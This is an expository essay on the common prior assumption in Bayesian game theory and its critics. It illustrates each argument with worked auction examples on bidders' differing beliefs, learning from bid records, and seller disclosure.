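Subjective probability theory doesn't imply a common prior. It requires a person's probabilities to fit together and to change by Bayes' rule, but leaves the choice of prior open. Kadane and Larkey (1982) applied this view of probability to game theory in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. They found that some distinctions theorists had cared about, such as the one between two-person and many-person games, seemed unimportant, while whether people play a game once or repeatedly mattered more than before.

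According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Harsanyi replied that a Bayesian could hold a "necessitarian" view, on which the situation determines the only probabilities a rational person can use. He suggested criteria for finding them, including simplicity and the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them.

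The principle of indifference gives different priors depending on which possibilities one treats as equally likely. Suppose a rival's value is the square root of the rival's income, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A bidder who treats all values as equally likely gives probability x to a value below x. A bidder who treats all incomes as equally likely gives it probability x², because the value is below x when the income is below x². Both bidders have followed the principle, but their priors are the two that led bidders with the same value to bid 0.3 and 0.4 in an earlier example.

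Hédoin adds a difficulty specific to games. Even if Ann has excellent criteria for choosing a prior, what she should expect Bob to do depends on Bob's beliefs. She can therefore rely on her criteria only if she thinks Bob uses them too, which is a subjective judgment. I expect this to matter more for beliefs about bids than for beliefs about private values, because what a coin is worth to Bob doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about him.

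An early version of Aumann's paper contained a bolder argument, which Gilboa (1992) preserved in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*. People differ because they have different genes and have lived different lives. If we imagine the players before they learn even their genes, they are "empty shells" that can reason but don't yet know who they will be. Nothing distinguishes one shell from another, so they must all have the same prior.

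Aumann dropped the argument after finding that two shells can have identical perspectives and still disagree. If each believes "I am more likely than the other to become player 1", their beliefs are worded the same but give different probabilities to the same event. Myerson's coaches disagree in the same way when both believe "my team will probably win". Rewriting the beliefs without the word "I" doesn't help, because a shell would then need to learn which shell it is, and Gilboa argues that it never could. If a radio announces that the shell by the window is David, the news is useless to a shell that doesn't already know it is by the window.

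The economist Robin Hanson looked instead at where priors come from. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines you learning that somebody put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random. You would probably want to change it back, so some origins of a prior are worse than others. To reason about origins, Hanson gives each person a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over the facts and over who ends up with which prior. Conditioned on the priors that everyone actually received, a person's pre-prior must give each event the same probability as that person's own prior.

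Suppose bidders 1 and 2 have priors that give bidder 3 a 0.7 and a 0.3 chance, respectively, of having a high value. Bidder 1 can imagine the opposite assignment, in which she holds 0.3 and bidder 2 holds 0.7. Her pre-prior must then put the probability of a high value at 0.7 under the actual assignment and 0.3 under the swapped one. If she thinks the two assignments were equally likely to begin with, she has to believe that the process that assigned the priors had a 0.7 chance of giving her the better one. Bidder 2 has to believe the same about himself. If they both think instead that the process had nothing to do with bidder 3's value, the swap can't change the probability of a high value, and 0.7 would have to equal 0.3. Hanson writes in the abstract of *Why Common Priors* (2001) that two Bayesians who think they were "just as likely" to receive each other's priors must have the same prior.

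Genes and upbringing don't seem to make one bidder more accurate than another about a rival's value, so priors that differ for either reason are hard to justify. The coaches' priors are also hard to justify if each coach admits that a job with the other team would have reversed their loyalty. But the theorem allows bidders to have different priors as long as each believes that their own had a special origin. Hanson claims only that the condition "usually" favours common priors, which is weaker than the claim in the post's title. The condition also assumes that people have beliefs about a state of ignorance in which they had no prior yet. Anyone who finds empty shells hard to picture will find this state hard to picture too.

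Nau (1992), in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, derives a common prior from gambles, without any such state. Someone who gives bidder 3's value a 0.6 chance of being high and also a 0.6 chance of being low would pay up to 60 for each of two tickets, one worth 100 if the value is high and the other worth 100 if it is low. Buying both at that price loses 20 for certain. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called people coherent if nobody can take money from them in this way. Nau applies this requirement to all the players together, supposing that they learn each other's probabilities and utilities from the gambles they accept. If one bidder gives the value a 0.7 chance of being high and another gives it a 0.3 chance, the first would pay up to 70 for the ticket on high and the second up to 70 for the ticket on low, so an outsider could collect 140 and pay out 100. Ruling out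 such profits reconciles the common prior with subjective probability, although it allows the players' actions to be statistically dependent, which a Nash equilibrium does not.

This argument applies the no-bet result as a standard of rationality. Its weakness is that it judges the two bidders together, although each is coherent alone and pleased with the ticket. Partners who share a bank account have a reason to care that they jointly lose 40, but rivals in an auction don't.

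### Beliefs without a prior stage

Another objection, from Gul (1998) in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, is that the common prior may not describe anybody's beliefs at any time. A model with a prior can be read in two ways. On one reading, the players actually held these probabilities at an earlier stage, before they received their private information. On the other, the model is only a notation for what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Gul argues that on this second reading it makes no sense to say that the players agreed at an earlier stage, because there was none.

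In some auctions, a common prior can describe what bidders believed at a real earlier time, before they received their private information. A builder who collects quotes from subcontractors in the week before a tender did not know what the job would cost until the quotes came in. But a collector who has always loved a certain coin has always known what it was worth to her, and Harsanyi's lottery over her possible tastes never took place.

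Aumann answered Gul in 1998 with a theorem, which Hédoin sets out. It covers a family of situations that differ in what the players know, and it has two axioms. Players with the same information have the same probabilities, and when one player learns something, she updates by Bayes' rule while the others' probabilities stay the same. If two bidders had no private information, they would share a distribution P by the first axiom. If each then learned their own type, they would condition P on it by the second. Their beliefs therefore have P as a common prior. Aumann accepted that this starting point may be hypothetical, because axioms often concern situations that never occur.

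That deals with the missing stage, but Hédoin objects that the first axiom restates the common prior assumption, so the theorem will persuade only people who already accept that assumption. Aumann also wrote that there was no evidence that players could have different priors and have common knowledge of the difference. Hédoin finds this surprising because it is easy to find people who have the same information and disagree, and he gives sports betting as an example.

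Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, agree with Gul that the prior stage is a problem, but think that consistency can have a meaning without one. When all beliefs are common knowledge, consistency means that the beliefs are equal. They propose that in other cases it means that beliefs are equal in every aspect that is common knowledge, such as the probability of an event or the expected value of a payment.

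They illustrate this with an example of Gul's. One person knows whether it is raining. The other puts the chance of rain at either 0.4 or 0.5, and the first person considers these equally likely whatever the weather. All of this is common knowledge. The beliefs fail the odds test, since the first person's ratio is 1 and the second person's is 1.5. Yet there is no event to which they commonly know that they give different probabilities. Bonanno and Nehring found the hidden disagreement in a payment, shown here in cents:

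| | Second person thinks 0.4 | Second person thinks 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0 | 22 |
| **No rain** | 20 | 2 |

The first person always expects 11 cents from it and the second always expects 12, and both know this. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two people have no such disagreement if and only if their beliefs are consistent in a weak sense, which allows the common prior to give some types probability zero.

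With three or more people the idea works less well. The matching condition then involves a different side payment for each person, and requires that no set of these payments adding up to zero leaves everyone expecting a profit. Bonanno and Nehring concede that this condition can no longer be interpreted as agreement about anything, and that it may be hard to explain without going back to a prior stage. Most auctions have more than two bidders, so Gul's objection still partly applies to them.

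### What the modeller gains

An economist can also assume a common prior simply because it makes for better models. Harsanyi's advice in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* to try a consistent model first is an argument of this kind, as is Myerson's remark that inconsistency often looks unnatural in a model. Aumann argued on practical grounds that a common prior lets economists isolate the effects of information.

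A common prior also gives expected revenue a definite meaning. Suppose the two bidders with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 each value the item at 0.8 and meet bidder 3 in separate auctions where the only bids are 0 and 1/2. Bidder 3 bids 1/2 with a high value and 0 otherwise. Bidder 2 is below the threshold of 0.4 and bids 0, so the seller receives 1/2 only if bidder 3's value is high. Expected revenue from bidder 2's auction is 0.15 by bidder 2's beliefs and 0.35 by bidder 1's. The economist has to choose one or bring in a third probability. (A common prior settles the choice, but if it is false, it settles on the wrong number.)

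Welfare is even harder to assess. An economist who respects each bidder's own beliefs will approve of the bet that a seller charged these two bidders 39 each to arrange, but one who adds up their gains under a single probability won't.

Aumann's main worry was that different priors explain too much. His example is a game in which the column player pays the row player these amounts:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
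|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees the row player at least 1, and Left guarantees that the column player pays no more than 1, so one would expect rational players to choose those. With different priors they needn't. Suppose the row player always chooses Centre or Bottom and believes with probability 2/3 that the column player's choice will match (Middle against Centre, or Right against Bottom). The column player always chooses Middle or Right and believes with probability 2/3 that the choices won't match. Each then expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, more than the 2 that either could get by switching to the safe choice, even though one player's gain is the other's loss. Aumann adds that in any two-person game without weakly dominated actions (those that another action always matches and sometimes beats), there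 are priors that let both players expect nearly the highest payoff the game offers them.

In *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Hellman quotes the economist Larry Samuelson's complaint that differing priors can generate "virtually any outcome". But Hellman sides with Stephen Morris, an economist who wrote the best-known critique of the common prior assumption, in denying that every outcome becomes possible without a common prior. Hédoin, who draws on Morris, replies that letting priors differ is no more arbitrary than letting preferences differ, which economists already do freely.

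In a first-price auction, a theory that allows different priors restricts bidding more than Aumann's game suggests. Suppose a bidder whose beliefs don't depend on the bidder's own value bids 0.4 when the item is worth 0.8 and 0.3 when it is worth 0.9. Let G(b) be the probability the bidder assigns to winning with a bid of b. For 0.4 to be the better bid at the lower value, 0.4 × G(0.4) must be at least 0.5 × G(0.3), so G(0.4) is at least 1.25 times G(0.3). For 0.3 to be the better bid at the higher value, 0.6 × G(0.3) must be at least 0.5 × G(0.4), so G(0.4) is at most 1.2 times G(0.3). No fixed prior satisfies both conditions. A model with a common prior can explain the bids by supposing that the bidder had heard a report that the rival was weak on the second occasion, so a common prior with unlimited private information can be the less restrictive theory.

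One of Morris's arguments against assuming a common prior, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), is that apparently reasonable people publicly disagree all the time, so a theory that rules this out will miss important things about the world. Lipman's example of coaches who knowingly disagree and still share a prior weakens the argument only a little, because their disagreement isn't common knowledge.

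Differing priors have also been useful in economics. Aumann cited a 1978 paper on speculation by Michael Harrison and David Kreps as a notable exception to the general habit of assuming a common prior. Investors in their model disagree about a share's future dividends and may pay more for it than they would if they had to keep it, because they expect to sell it later to someone more optimistic. Bidders who buy in order to resell could reason in the same way.

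### Bidders who prepare for the worst

The doctrine and its critics both divide disagreements into those that come from information and those that come from opinion, but some bidders' beliefs are hard to classify as either. *Endogenous Worst-Case Beliefs in First-Price Auctions*, a 2018 discussion paper by Gretschko and Mass, describes a company that takes its competitors' products apart before bidding for a contract. The company can identify the components, but not the production process or the equipment, so it may learn little more than the range and average of its competitors' costs. Gretschko and Mass, who have advised bidders in large auctions, report that such bidders typically draw up several scenarios and tailor their strategy to the worst one.

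In *Worst-Case Subjective-Belief Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*, they turn this into a model. The mean and the possible values are common knowledge. Each bidder picks a distribution for the rival's value that fits both, possibly a different one for each value the bidder might have, and bids optimally given that distribution and the rival's bidding rule. Many equilibria satisfy this description, and Gretschko and Mass select the one in which every type expects the lowest payoff. With two bidders, a mean of 0.5 and five possible values, it looks like this:

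| Own value | Rival 0 | Rival 0.25 | Rival 0.5 | Rival 0.75 | Rival 1 | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.25** | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **0.5** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **0.75** | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | random, 0.50 to 0.61 |
| **1** | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 | random, 0.61 to 0.71 |

A bidder whose value is no higher than the mean can imagine that no rival has a lower value, and so expects to gain nothing and bids all of it. A bidder with a value of 0.75 can't imagine this, because the average would be too high. The worst belief for this bidder puts as much weight as possible on a rival who also has 0.75, and just enough on weaker rivals to make it worth outbidding them. Bids of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 then all give the same expected gain, about 0.14.

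These beliefs have no common prior. A bidder with value 0.75 assigns probability 0.27 to a rival having value 0.5, while a bidder with value 0.5 assigns probability zero to a rival having value 0.75. A common prior would have to give that pair of values both positive and zero probability. Lipman's construction can't match beliefs like these at every finite order either, because one bidder rules out a value that the other knows they have.

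By the definition, the bidders have a difference of opinion, although neither has an opinion about the market in the ordinary sense. They have the same facts about each other, and if bidder 1's value changed from 0.5 to 0.75, she would change her belief about bidder 2 without having learned anything about him. Gretschko and Mass note in the 2018 version that a different auction format would generate different worst-case beliefs. An ordinary opinion about a rival wouldn't depend on the auction format.

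If the belief is taken literally, a bidder with a value of 0.5 is certain that the rival's value is exactly 0.5, and should stake 1,000 on it to win 1. A cautious bidder would refuse, because in the worst case the rival has a different value and the bet loses. For the cautious bidder, the belief is only a way of choosing a bid and doesn't carry over to other decisions. Gretschko and Mass treat their bidders as ordinary Bayesians who hold these beliefs and use the worst case only to choose among equilibria. Such bidders should take the bet, so this is a doubtful description of the companies that Gretschko and Mass advised.

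People sometimes refuse bets because the other side may know more, rather than out of caution. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, shows that people with different priors and private information will bet for or against an event at good enough odds, but refuse both sides at odds in between. Suppose a bidder thinks a rival's value is equally likely to be high or low, and is offered a ticket that pays 100 if it is high. A third of the people who sell such tickets know the answer and sell only when the value is low, and the rest sell regardless. Given the offer, the bidder lowers the probability of a high value to 0.4 and will pay at most 40. If the same proportion of buyers are informed, the bidder won't sell such a ticket for less than 60. An observer might mistake this gap for fear of the unknown.

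The seller's revenue depends on which account of caution is right. If the five values are equally likely, the bids in the table earn the seller about 0.53 on average, compared with 0.30 in a second-price auction. Gretschko and Mass prove that their worst-case equilibrium earns more than the second-price auction whatever the true distribution is. In the 2018 version, where each bidder considers the worst distribution against a fixed bidding rule instead of the worst equilibrium, either format can earn more, depending on the mean and the possible values. So a seller who knows that the bidders are cautious also needs to know what they are cautious about to choose between the formats.

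## What bidders can learn from bidding history

The companies that Gretschko and Mass advised had little more to go on than a range and an average. Other bidders can look up what people bid in earlier auctions. On eBay, for example, they could see the past month's bids on similar items (Jehiel 2010, *Manipulative Auction Design*). Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues defend letting two bidders hold different distributions for the same rival on the grounds that bidders may see such records "with varying degrees of information". Whether a record can lead two bidders to hold different distributions depends on who has seen it and what they believed beforehand.

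### Who has seen the record

Bidder 3, the rival from earlier, is strong or weak with probability 1/2 each. Suppose a strong bidder 3 bids 1/2 in 80% of auctions, a weak one does so in 20%, and both bid 0 otherwise. The seller publishes bidder 3's last four bids, three high ones followed by a low one. Each high bid multiplies the odds that bidder 3 is strong by 4, and each low bid divides them by 4, so the odds are now 16 to 1. The next bid is therefore high with probability 0.8 × 16/17 + 0.2 × 1/17, or about 0.76. Bidders who started from the same prior and saw the same four bids can disagree about bidder 3 only if at least one of them also has private information.

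Suppose bidder 2 entered the market late and has seen only the last bid, the low one. He puts the odds that bidder 3 is strong at 1 to 4, and the probability that the next bid is high at 0.32. If both bidders have a value of 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, so bidder 1 bids 1/2 and bidder 2 bids 0. Their beliefs are consistent because each has conditioned the same distribution on a different part of the record. If bidder 1 told bidder 2 her estimate of 0.76, he would adopt it, since she has seen everything he has.

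This assumes bidder 2 considers that others may have seen more than he has. The uninformed players in Casaburi and colleagues' data-selling game did not consider this, so unequal access to a record left them without a common prior.

A third possibility is that both bidders have read all four bids, but bidder 2 was 99% sure from the start that bidder 3 is weak. After reading the bids, he puts the odds that bidder 3 is strong at 16 to 99 and expects a high bid with probability 0.28. He and bidder 1 have no information left to exchange, so their disagreement is a difference of opinion.

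Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues' argument therefore holds when some bidders have seen only part of the record, though the record then isn't a public signal in the strict sense. It doesn't support the grid of distributions in their model. Beliefs there are fixed, and a common prior would leave only one distribution for each rival, so bidders who hold different distributions for the same rival must differ in opinion.

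### How a shared record shrinks a difference of opinion

Bidders who differ in opinion move closer together when they read the same record. The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe an opinion about how often a rival bids high. A bidder with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) reasons as if they had already seen the rival make *a* high bids and *b* low ones, and expects a high bid with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *k* high bids in *n* auctions, Bayes' rule turns the prior into Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), as QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains.

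Suppose an optimist about high bids starts from Beta(8, 2) and a pessimist from Beta(2, 8), and the rival bids high in 60% of auctions:

| Auctions seen | Optimist's probability of a high bid | Pessimist's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.618 | 0.564 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.596 | 0.006 |

With a value of 0.8, the pessimist at first bids 0 and the optimist bids 1/2. After ten auctions the pessimist is indifferent between the two bids, and from then on both bid 1/2. After 100 auctions they still differ in opinion, but the difference affects their bids only if they value the item at between about 0.69 and 0.72. At a value of 0.7, the threshold is 0.6, so the optimist bids 1/2 and the pessimist bids 0. They also expect to gain less from betting with each other. If they trade a ticket that pays 100 on a high bid,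 at a price halfway between their valuations, each expects to gain 30 before the first auction and 2.7 after the hundredth.

How quickly the bidders' beliefs converge depends on how firmly they held their initial opinions. Both priors here carry the weight of ten auctions. Suppose the optimist had started from Beta(800, 200) and the pessimist from Beta(200, 800), which have the same averages but the weight of a thousand auctions. The same 100 auctions would then leave their estimates at 0.78 and 0.24, and they would still bid differently.

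David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and suppose that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. Then the person who holds Q is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero as observations accumulate. For both people to be certain of this, they must agree on which events have probability zero. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, recount that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the theorem in 1993 to conclude that players in a repeated game will eventually agree about the future course of play.

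The proof uses the ratio Z, which is the probability of the observations so far under Q divided by their probability under P. For the person who holds P, the expected value of Z after the next observation always equals its present value. Because Z also can't fall below zero, it must settle down. Z changes whenever the two people gave different probabilities to what happened next, so if it settles at a positive number, their predictions must have come together. The condition on impossible events ensures that, for the person who holds Q, Z doesn't approach zero, where it could keep halving forever as their predictions continued to differ.

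If the rival keeps bidding high 60% of the time, Z for the optimist and the pessimist settles at (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11.4. Somebody who had found the two priors equally credible would end up thinking the optimist's about 11.4 times as credible, and further bids would not change that. With a long enough record, the two bidders make practically identical predictions, but the record doesn't prove who had the better prior.

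The theorem would not apply if the bidders had no doubts at all. If one is certain that a rival bids high in exactly 80% of auctions, and another is certain that the rival does so in exactly 20%, neither will ever change their estimate, however many auctions they observe. Each gives probability one to a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible.

Merging in the theorem's sense is also more demanding than agreeing about the next bid. QuantEcon simulates two people with the priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) who watch 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. By the end their probabilities for the next toss are about 0.01 apart. But there is still an event in the future to which they give probabilities 0.23 apart, down from 0.99 at the start. (Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this coin, since both people gave a bias of exactly 0.65 probability zero. Another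 theorem shows that their opinions merge anyway.)

### The same record with different interpretations

Many economists justify the common prior assumption by arguing that people who learn from a long shared experience will have come to agree, whatever they believed at first. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that agreement can fail even when Blackwell and Dubins's condition holds. People who agree about future observations may still disagree about the underlying facts, because they are unsure how the observations are connected to the facts.

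Their binary example can be restated in terms of bidding. Two bidders want to know whether a rival is strong. Bidder 1 is 99% sure that strong rivals bid high in 74% to 76% of auctions, and weak ones in 24% to 26%. Bidder 2 is 99% sure that the ranges are 69% to 71% and 29% to 31%. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that high bids are unrelated to strength, in which case any frequency of high bids is equally likely. Before seeing any bids, bidder 1 thinks the rival is strong with probability 1/3, and bidder 2 with probability 2/3.

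If a very long record shows high bids in 75% of auctions, bidder 1 becomes practically certain that the rival is strong. For bidder 2, 75% is outside both ranges, so he decides that the bids are uninformative and still gives a probability of 2/3 that the rival is strong. The bidders now agree that the next bid is high with probability 0.75, but no further auctions will bring them closer on whether the rival is strong. With these priors, their probabilities that the rival is strong end up differing by about 1/3 or more whatever the record shows. Before the auctions begin, each bidder is nearly certain that he will learn the truth and that the other won't.

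If both bidders were certain that strong rivals bid high 70% of the time and weak ones 30%, they would attribute any frequency of high bids above 70% to luck and agree that the rival is strong. Acemoglu and colleagues find it unrealistic that people would be so unwilling to question their model. They give the example of finding traces of nuclear material in every building in a country. Most people would suspect their instruments rather than conclude that every building houses a weapons programme.

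Even a tiny amount of doubt about how to read the signals can be enough to make people expect to disagree forever. For every model without such doubt, Acemoglu and colleagues construct others arbitrarily close to it in which this happens. In their main example, agreement is fragile in this way if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in the Pareto distribution, and robust if it falls off fast, as in the normal distribution. Even in the fragile cases, two people's beliefs can be very close for a long time before they drift apart, so a long period of agreement doesn't show that the disagreement is over.

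In an auction with private values, a bidder who will face the same rival again under the same rules needs to know only how the rival bids. Both bidders have that number, 0.75, so their disagreement about the rival's strength doesn't affect their bids. The disagreement matters if the seller changes the rules, because a strong rival and a weak one may respond differently, or if a bidder is considering reselling the item to the rival.

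### From past bids to values

A subjective prior is a distribution over a rival's value, but the record contains bids. In a first-price auction, people bid less than the item is worth to them, so bidders have to correct for this shading to learn about values from the record.

Suppose there are n bidders, and each rival's bid is below b with probability G(b), independently of the others, with density g(b). A bid of b then beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected gain is (v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting its rate of change to zero and solving for v gives

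v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) g(b)).

Everything on the right-hand side can come from a record of bids. In 2000, Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong used this formula to develop a method for estimating bidders' values without assuming any particular shape for their distribution.

Two bidders with uniform values on [0,1] each bid half their value, so their bids are uniform on [0, 1/2]. Then G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula gives v = b + b = 2b, which recovers each bidder's value. With ten bidders, each bids nine tenths of their value, and the formula gives v = b + b/9 = 10b/9, which is again correct.

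But the formula uses the frequencies in the record, while the bidders chose their bids using their own beliefs, so it gives the right values only if the two match. Suppose the true values of two bidders are uniform on [0,1], while both bidders believe that values are below x with probability x². They share a prior, so their beliefs are consistent, and in equilibrium each bids two thirds of their value. The record then shows bids that are uniform on [0, 2/3], and the formula again gives v = 2b. A bidder with a value of 0.6 bids 0.4, and the economist concludes that the item is worth 0.8 to that bidder. Every estimate is a third too high, because the bidders bid more when they overestimate their rivals' values, and the economist attributes the higher bids to higher values. Jehiel and Mierendorff (2024), in *Auction design with data-driven misspecifications*, point out that empirical research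 on auctions generally assumes that bidders are in equilibrium with correct beliefs.

The formula also leaves out later auctions. A bidder who will face the same rivals again, and knows the seller publishes bids, has a reason to bid low so that her rivals underestimate her and compete less hard next time. If the item is worth 0.8 to her and she bids 0.3 instead of 0.4, the formula puts its value at 0.6. Hiding losing bids creates a different distortion, because a winner may lower her next bid just to find out how little she needs to pay.

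### What the seller discloses

Many sellers publish only the winning bid. If two bidders are alike and bid independently, this is enough to work out how each one bids. The winning bid is below b with probability G(b)², where G(b) is the probability that one bidder bids below b, so taking the square root gives G(b). Without those assumptions, the record may be ambiguous. Suppose that in a long list of auctions between the same two people, half the winning bids are 1/2 and half are 0. The two may be alike, each bidding 1/2 with probability 0.29, or one may always bid 0 while the other bids 1/2 half the time. A newcomer with a value of 0.8 who is about to face the more active of the two should bid 0 if they are alike, and 1/2 if they aren't. The newcomer could tell these cases apart from the winners' names, but not from a longer list of winning bids.

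Bidders may also learn too little. Suppose the item is worth 0.8 to Ann and never more than 0.1 to Bob. Ann believes that Bob's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Her expected gain from a bid of b is (0.8 − b) × b/0.4, which keeps rising until b reaches 0.4, so she bids 0.4. She wins every time, as she expected, and the seller publishes only the winning bid, which is hers. Bob has no reason to change his bid either, because he would have to pay more than the item is worth to him to win. Ann could win with a bid of 0.11, but as long as the losing bids stay secret, she observes nothing that would show her this, and the seller collects 0.4 instead of about 0.1.

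Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and what they observe agrees with those beliefs, which may still be wrong about anything they don't observe. Learning can therefore settle on outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, as Fudenberg and Levine explain in their review, *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009). Esponda (2008) studied how disclosure rules affect what bidders learn in first-price auctions when bidders are symmetric and their private signals are affiliated.

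Jehiel considers sellers who publish every bid but not who made it. His bidders each take part in one auction and know nothing about their rivals beforehand. If collectors and dealers bid differently but the record mixes their bids, a newcomer can't tell how dealers bid, and Jehiel assumes she expects every rival to bid like the mixture. In what he calls an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, everybody bids optimally given this expectation, and the resulting bids produce the same mixture.

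We can work this out for the earlier auction, where the weak bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the strong bidder's is uniform on [0,2]. Both respond to the same record, so they bid the same amount when they have the same value. A bidder with a value up to 1 bids half of it, and a strong bidder with a value of 2 bids 0.75. The item always goes to the bidder who values it most, unlike in the ordinary equilibrium. The seller earns about 0.47 on average, compared with 0.46 in the ordinary equilibrium and 0.42 in a second-price auction. The extra money comes from strong bidders, who overestimate a weak rival. A strong bidder with a value of 2 pays 0.75, although the weak rival's value averages only 0.5.

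Jehiel proves that with two bidders whose values are independent and have the same range, publishing past bids without names always makes the first-price auction efficient and more profitable than the second-price auction, however different the bidders are. He also shows that a seller can earn more than the best auction would under ordinary equilibrium by using two auction formats and publishing the bids without stating which format each came from, though less than if the seller knew the bidders' values.

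The beliefs of Ann, Bob and Jehiel's bidders are wrong but need not be inconsistent. If all bidders assume the anonymous record describes a single kind of bidder, they assign the same distribution to each rival's value, and independent draws from that distribution give a common prior. Hiding the names then leads them to make the same mistake without differing in opinion.

A record can also mislead novices by containing too much. Jehiel and Mierendorff consider auctions where bidders can only estimate what the item is worth to them. The record lists all bids and what the item later turned out to be worth to each bidder, but not the estimates bidders had at the time. Suppose there are two bidders, and the item turns out to be worth either 1 or 0 to each. A bidder's estimate is the probability that it will be worth 1, and is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The two bidders' estimates match 80%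 of the time, and bidders with an estimate of 0.8 bid high.

A novice who studies the record will find that the rival bid high 68% of the time when the item proved to be worth 1 to a bidder, and only 32% of the time when it proved to be worth 0. If her own estimate is 0.8, she combines it with the record as if the two were independent and concludes that the item is worth 1 to her with probability 0.89 if the rival bids high. But the rival's bid contains no information about her value beyond what is in her own estimate. High bids and high values are correlated in the record only because both are correlated with high estimates, which the record omits. An experienced bidder knows this and keeps her estimate at 0.8.

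The novice's mistake matters even in a second-price auction, where it is normally safe to ignore one's rivals. Novices there bid more than their estimate when it is high and less when it is low, so a novice can outbid an experienced bidder to whom the item is worth slightly more. Jehiel and Mierendorff prove that, except in special cases, any auction with both kinds of bidder will sometimes give the item to the wrong one. The result applies to auctions in which higher bids improve the chance of winning, and it requires that the item's later value have at least three possible levels and that the estimates be correlated. Both groups have access to the same data but continue to hold different beliefs because they interpret it with different models.

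### Learning bidding rules and types together

Equilibrium with inconsistent beliefs assumes that bidders know one another's bidding rules exactly but disagree about how likely each type is. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, ask how players who learn from experience could end up in this position.

In their example, two players each choose between a sure payoff of 3/4 and a bet on whether a third player will go left or right. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The third player always goes left in the first state of the world and right in the second, and the two states are equally likely. But player 1 is 90% sure of the first state, and player 2 is 90% sure of the second. Since both know the third player's rule, player 1 bets on left, player 2 bets on right, and each expects to get 0.9. This is an equilibrium with differing priors. But if they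 play repeatedly and see what the third player does, they find that each direction comes up half the time and the bets pay only 1/2 on average. They then both take the sure payoff.

Something similar happens to the two earlier bidders who faced bidder 3. One put the probability that bidder 3 has a high value at 0.7 and so bid 1/2, and the other put it at 0.3 and so bid 0. If bidder 3's value is actually high half the time, half of the bids on record will be 1/2. Both bidders will come to expect a high bid with probability 0.5, and both will bid 1/2.

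Dekel and colleagues prove a general version for games with private values in which players see each other's actions. Any self-confirming equilibrium has the same strategies as a Nash equilibrium in which everybody has the correct prior, and therefore a common one. An auction with private values and published bids meets these conditions. Players must forecast others' actions correctly, but their beliefs about types can be wrong. If bids are uniform on [0, 1/2], one bidder may think that rivals have values up to 1 and bid half their value, while another thinks that they have values up to 2/3 and bid three quarters of it. This disagreement can last forever because it doesn't affect anyone's bids. In an equilibrium with inconsistent beliefs, bidders agree about each other's bidding rules but disagree about the distribution of types, so they predict different bids, and at least one prediction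 will not match the record.

Jackson and Kalai (1997), in *Social Learning in Recurring Games*, study a case closer to most auctions, in which a new group plays each time and consults public information about earlier groups. According to Dekel and colleagues, play in Jackson and Kalai's model converges to an equilibrium with correct priors, and one of the paper's examples is a repeated first-price auction with private values and published winning bids. However, as the example of Ann and Bob shows, bidders learn nothing from winning bids about a rival who always loses.

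Bidders learn even more if the same people meet every time and their values never change. Hon-Snir, Monderer and Sela, in *A Learning Approach to Auctions*, prove that when such bidders base their bids on rivals' past behavior, using either of two broad families of learning rules, their bids eventually reach an equilibrium of the auction in which everyone knows everyone's value. The initial probabilities of the types then no longer matter, because each bidder has in effect learned every rival's type.

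Dekel and colleagues admit some exceptions. Players who see nothing of what happened can go on believing anything. In one of the paper's examples, each of two players is certain of a different version of the payoffs. Both have an action that they consider best whatever the other does, so their equilibrium survives however long they watch each other's moves. That example doesn't apply to auctions with private values, because the bidders know their own payoffs. But a bidder who has no access to records and stays away from auctions because the rivals seem too strong may never discover that they are weak.

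The argument also does not apply to players who reach an equilibrium by reasoning instead of experience. Dekel and colleagues consider such reasoning a weak defence of equilibrium, because a game may have several equilibria and finding one can take more information and calculation than people can manage. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's analysis supports this view, because careful reasoning alone limited the bids of two bidders with uniformly distributed values but did not determine them exactly.

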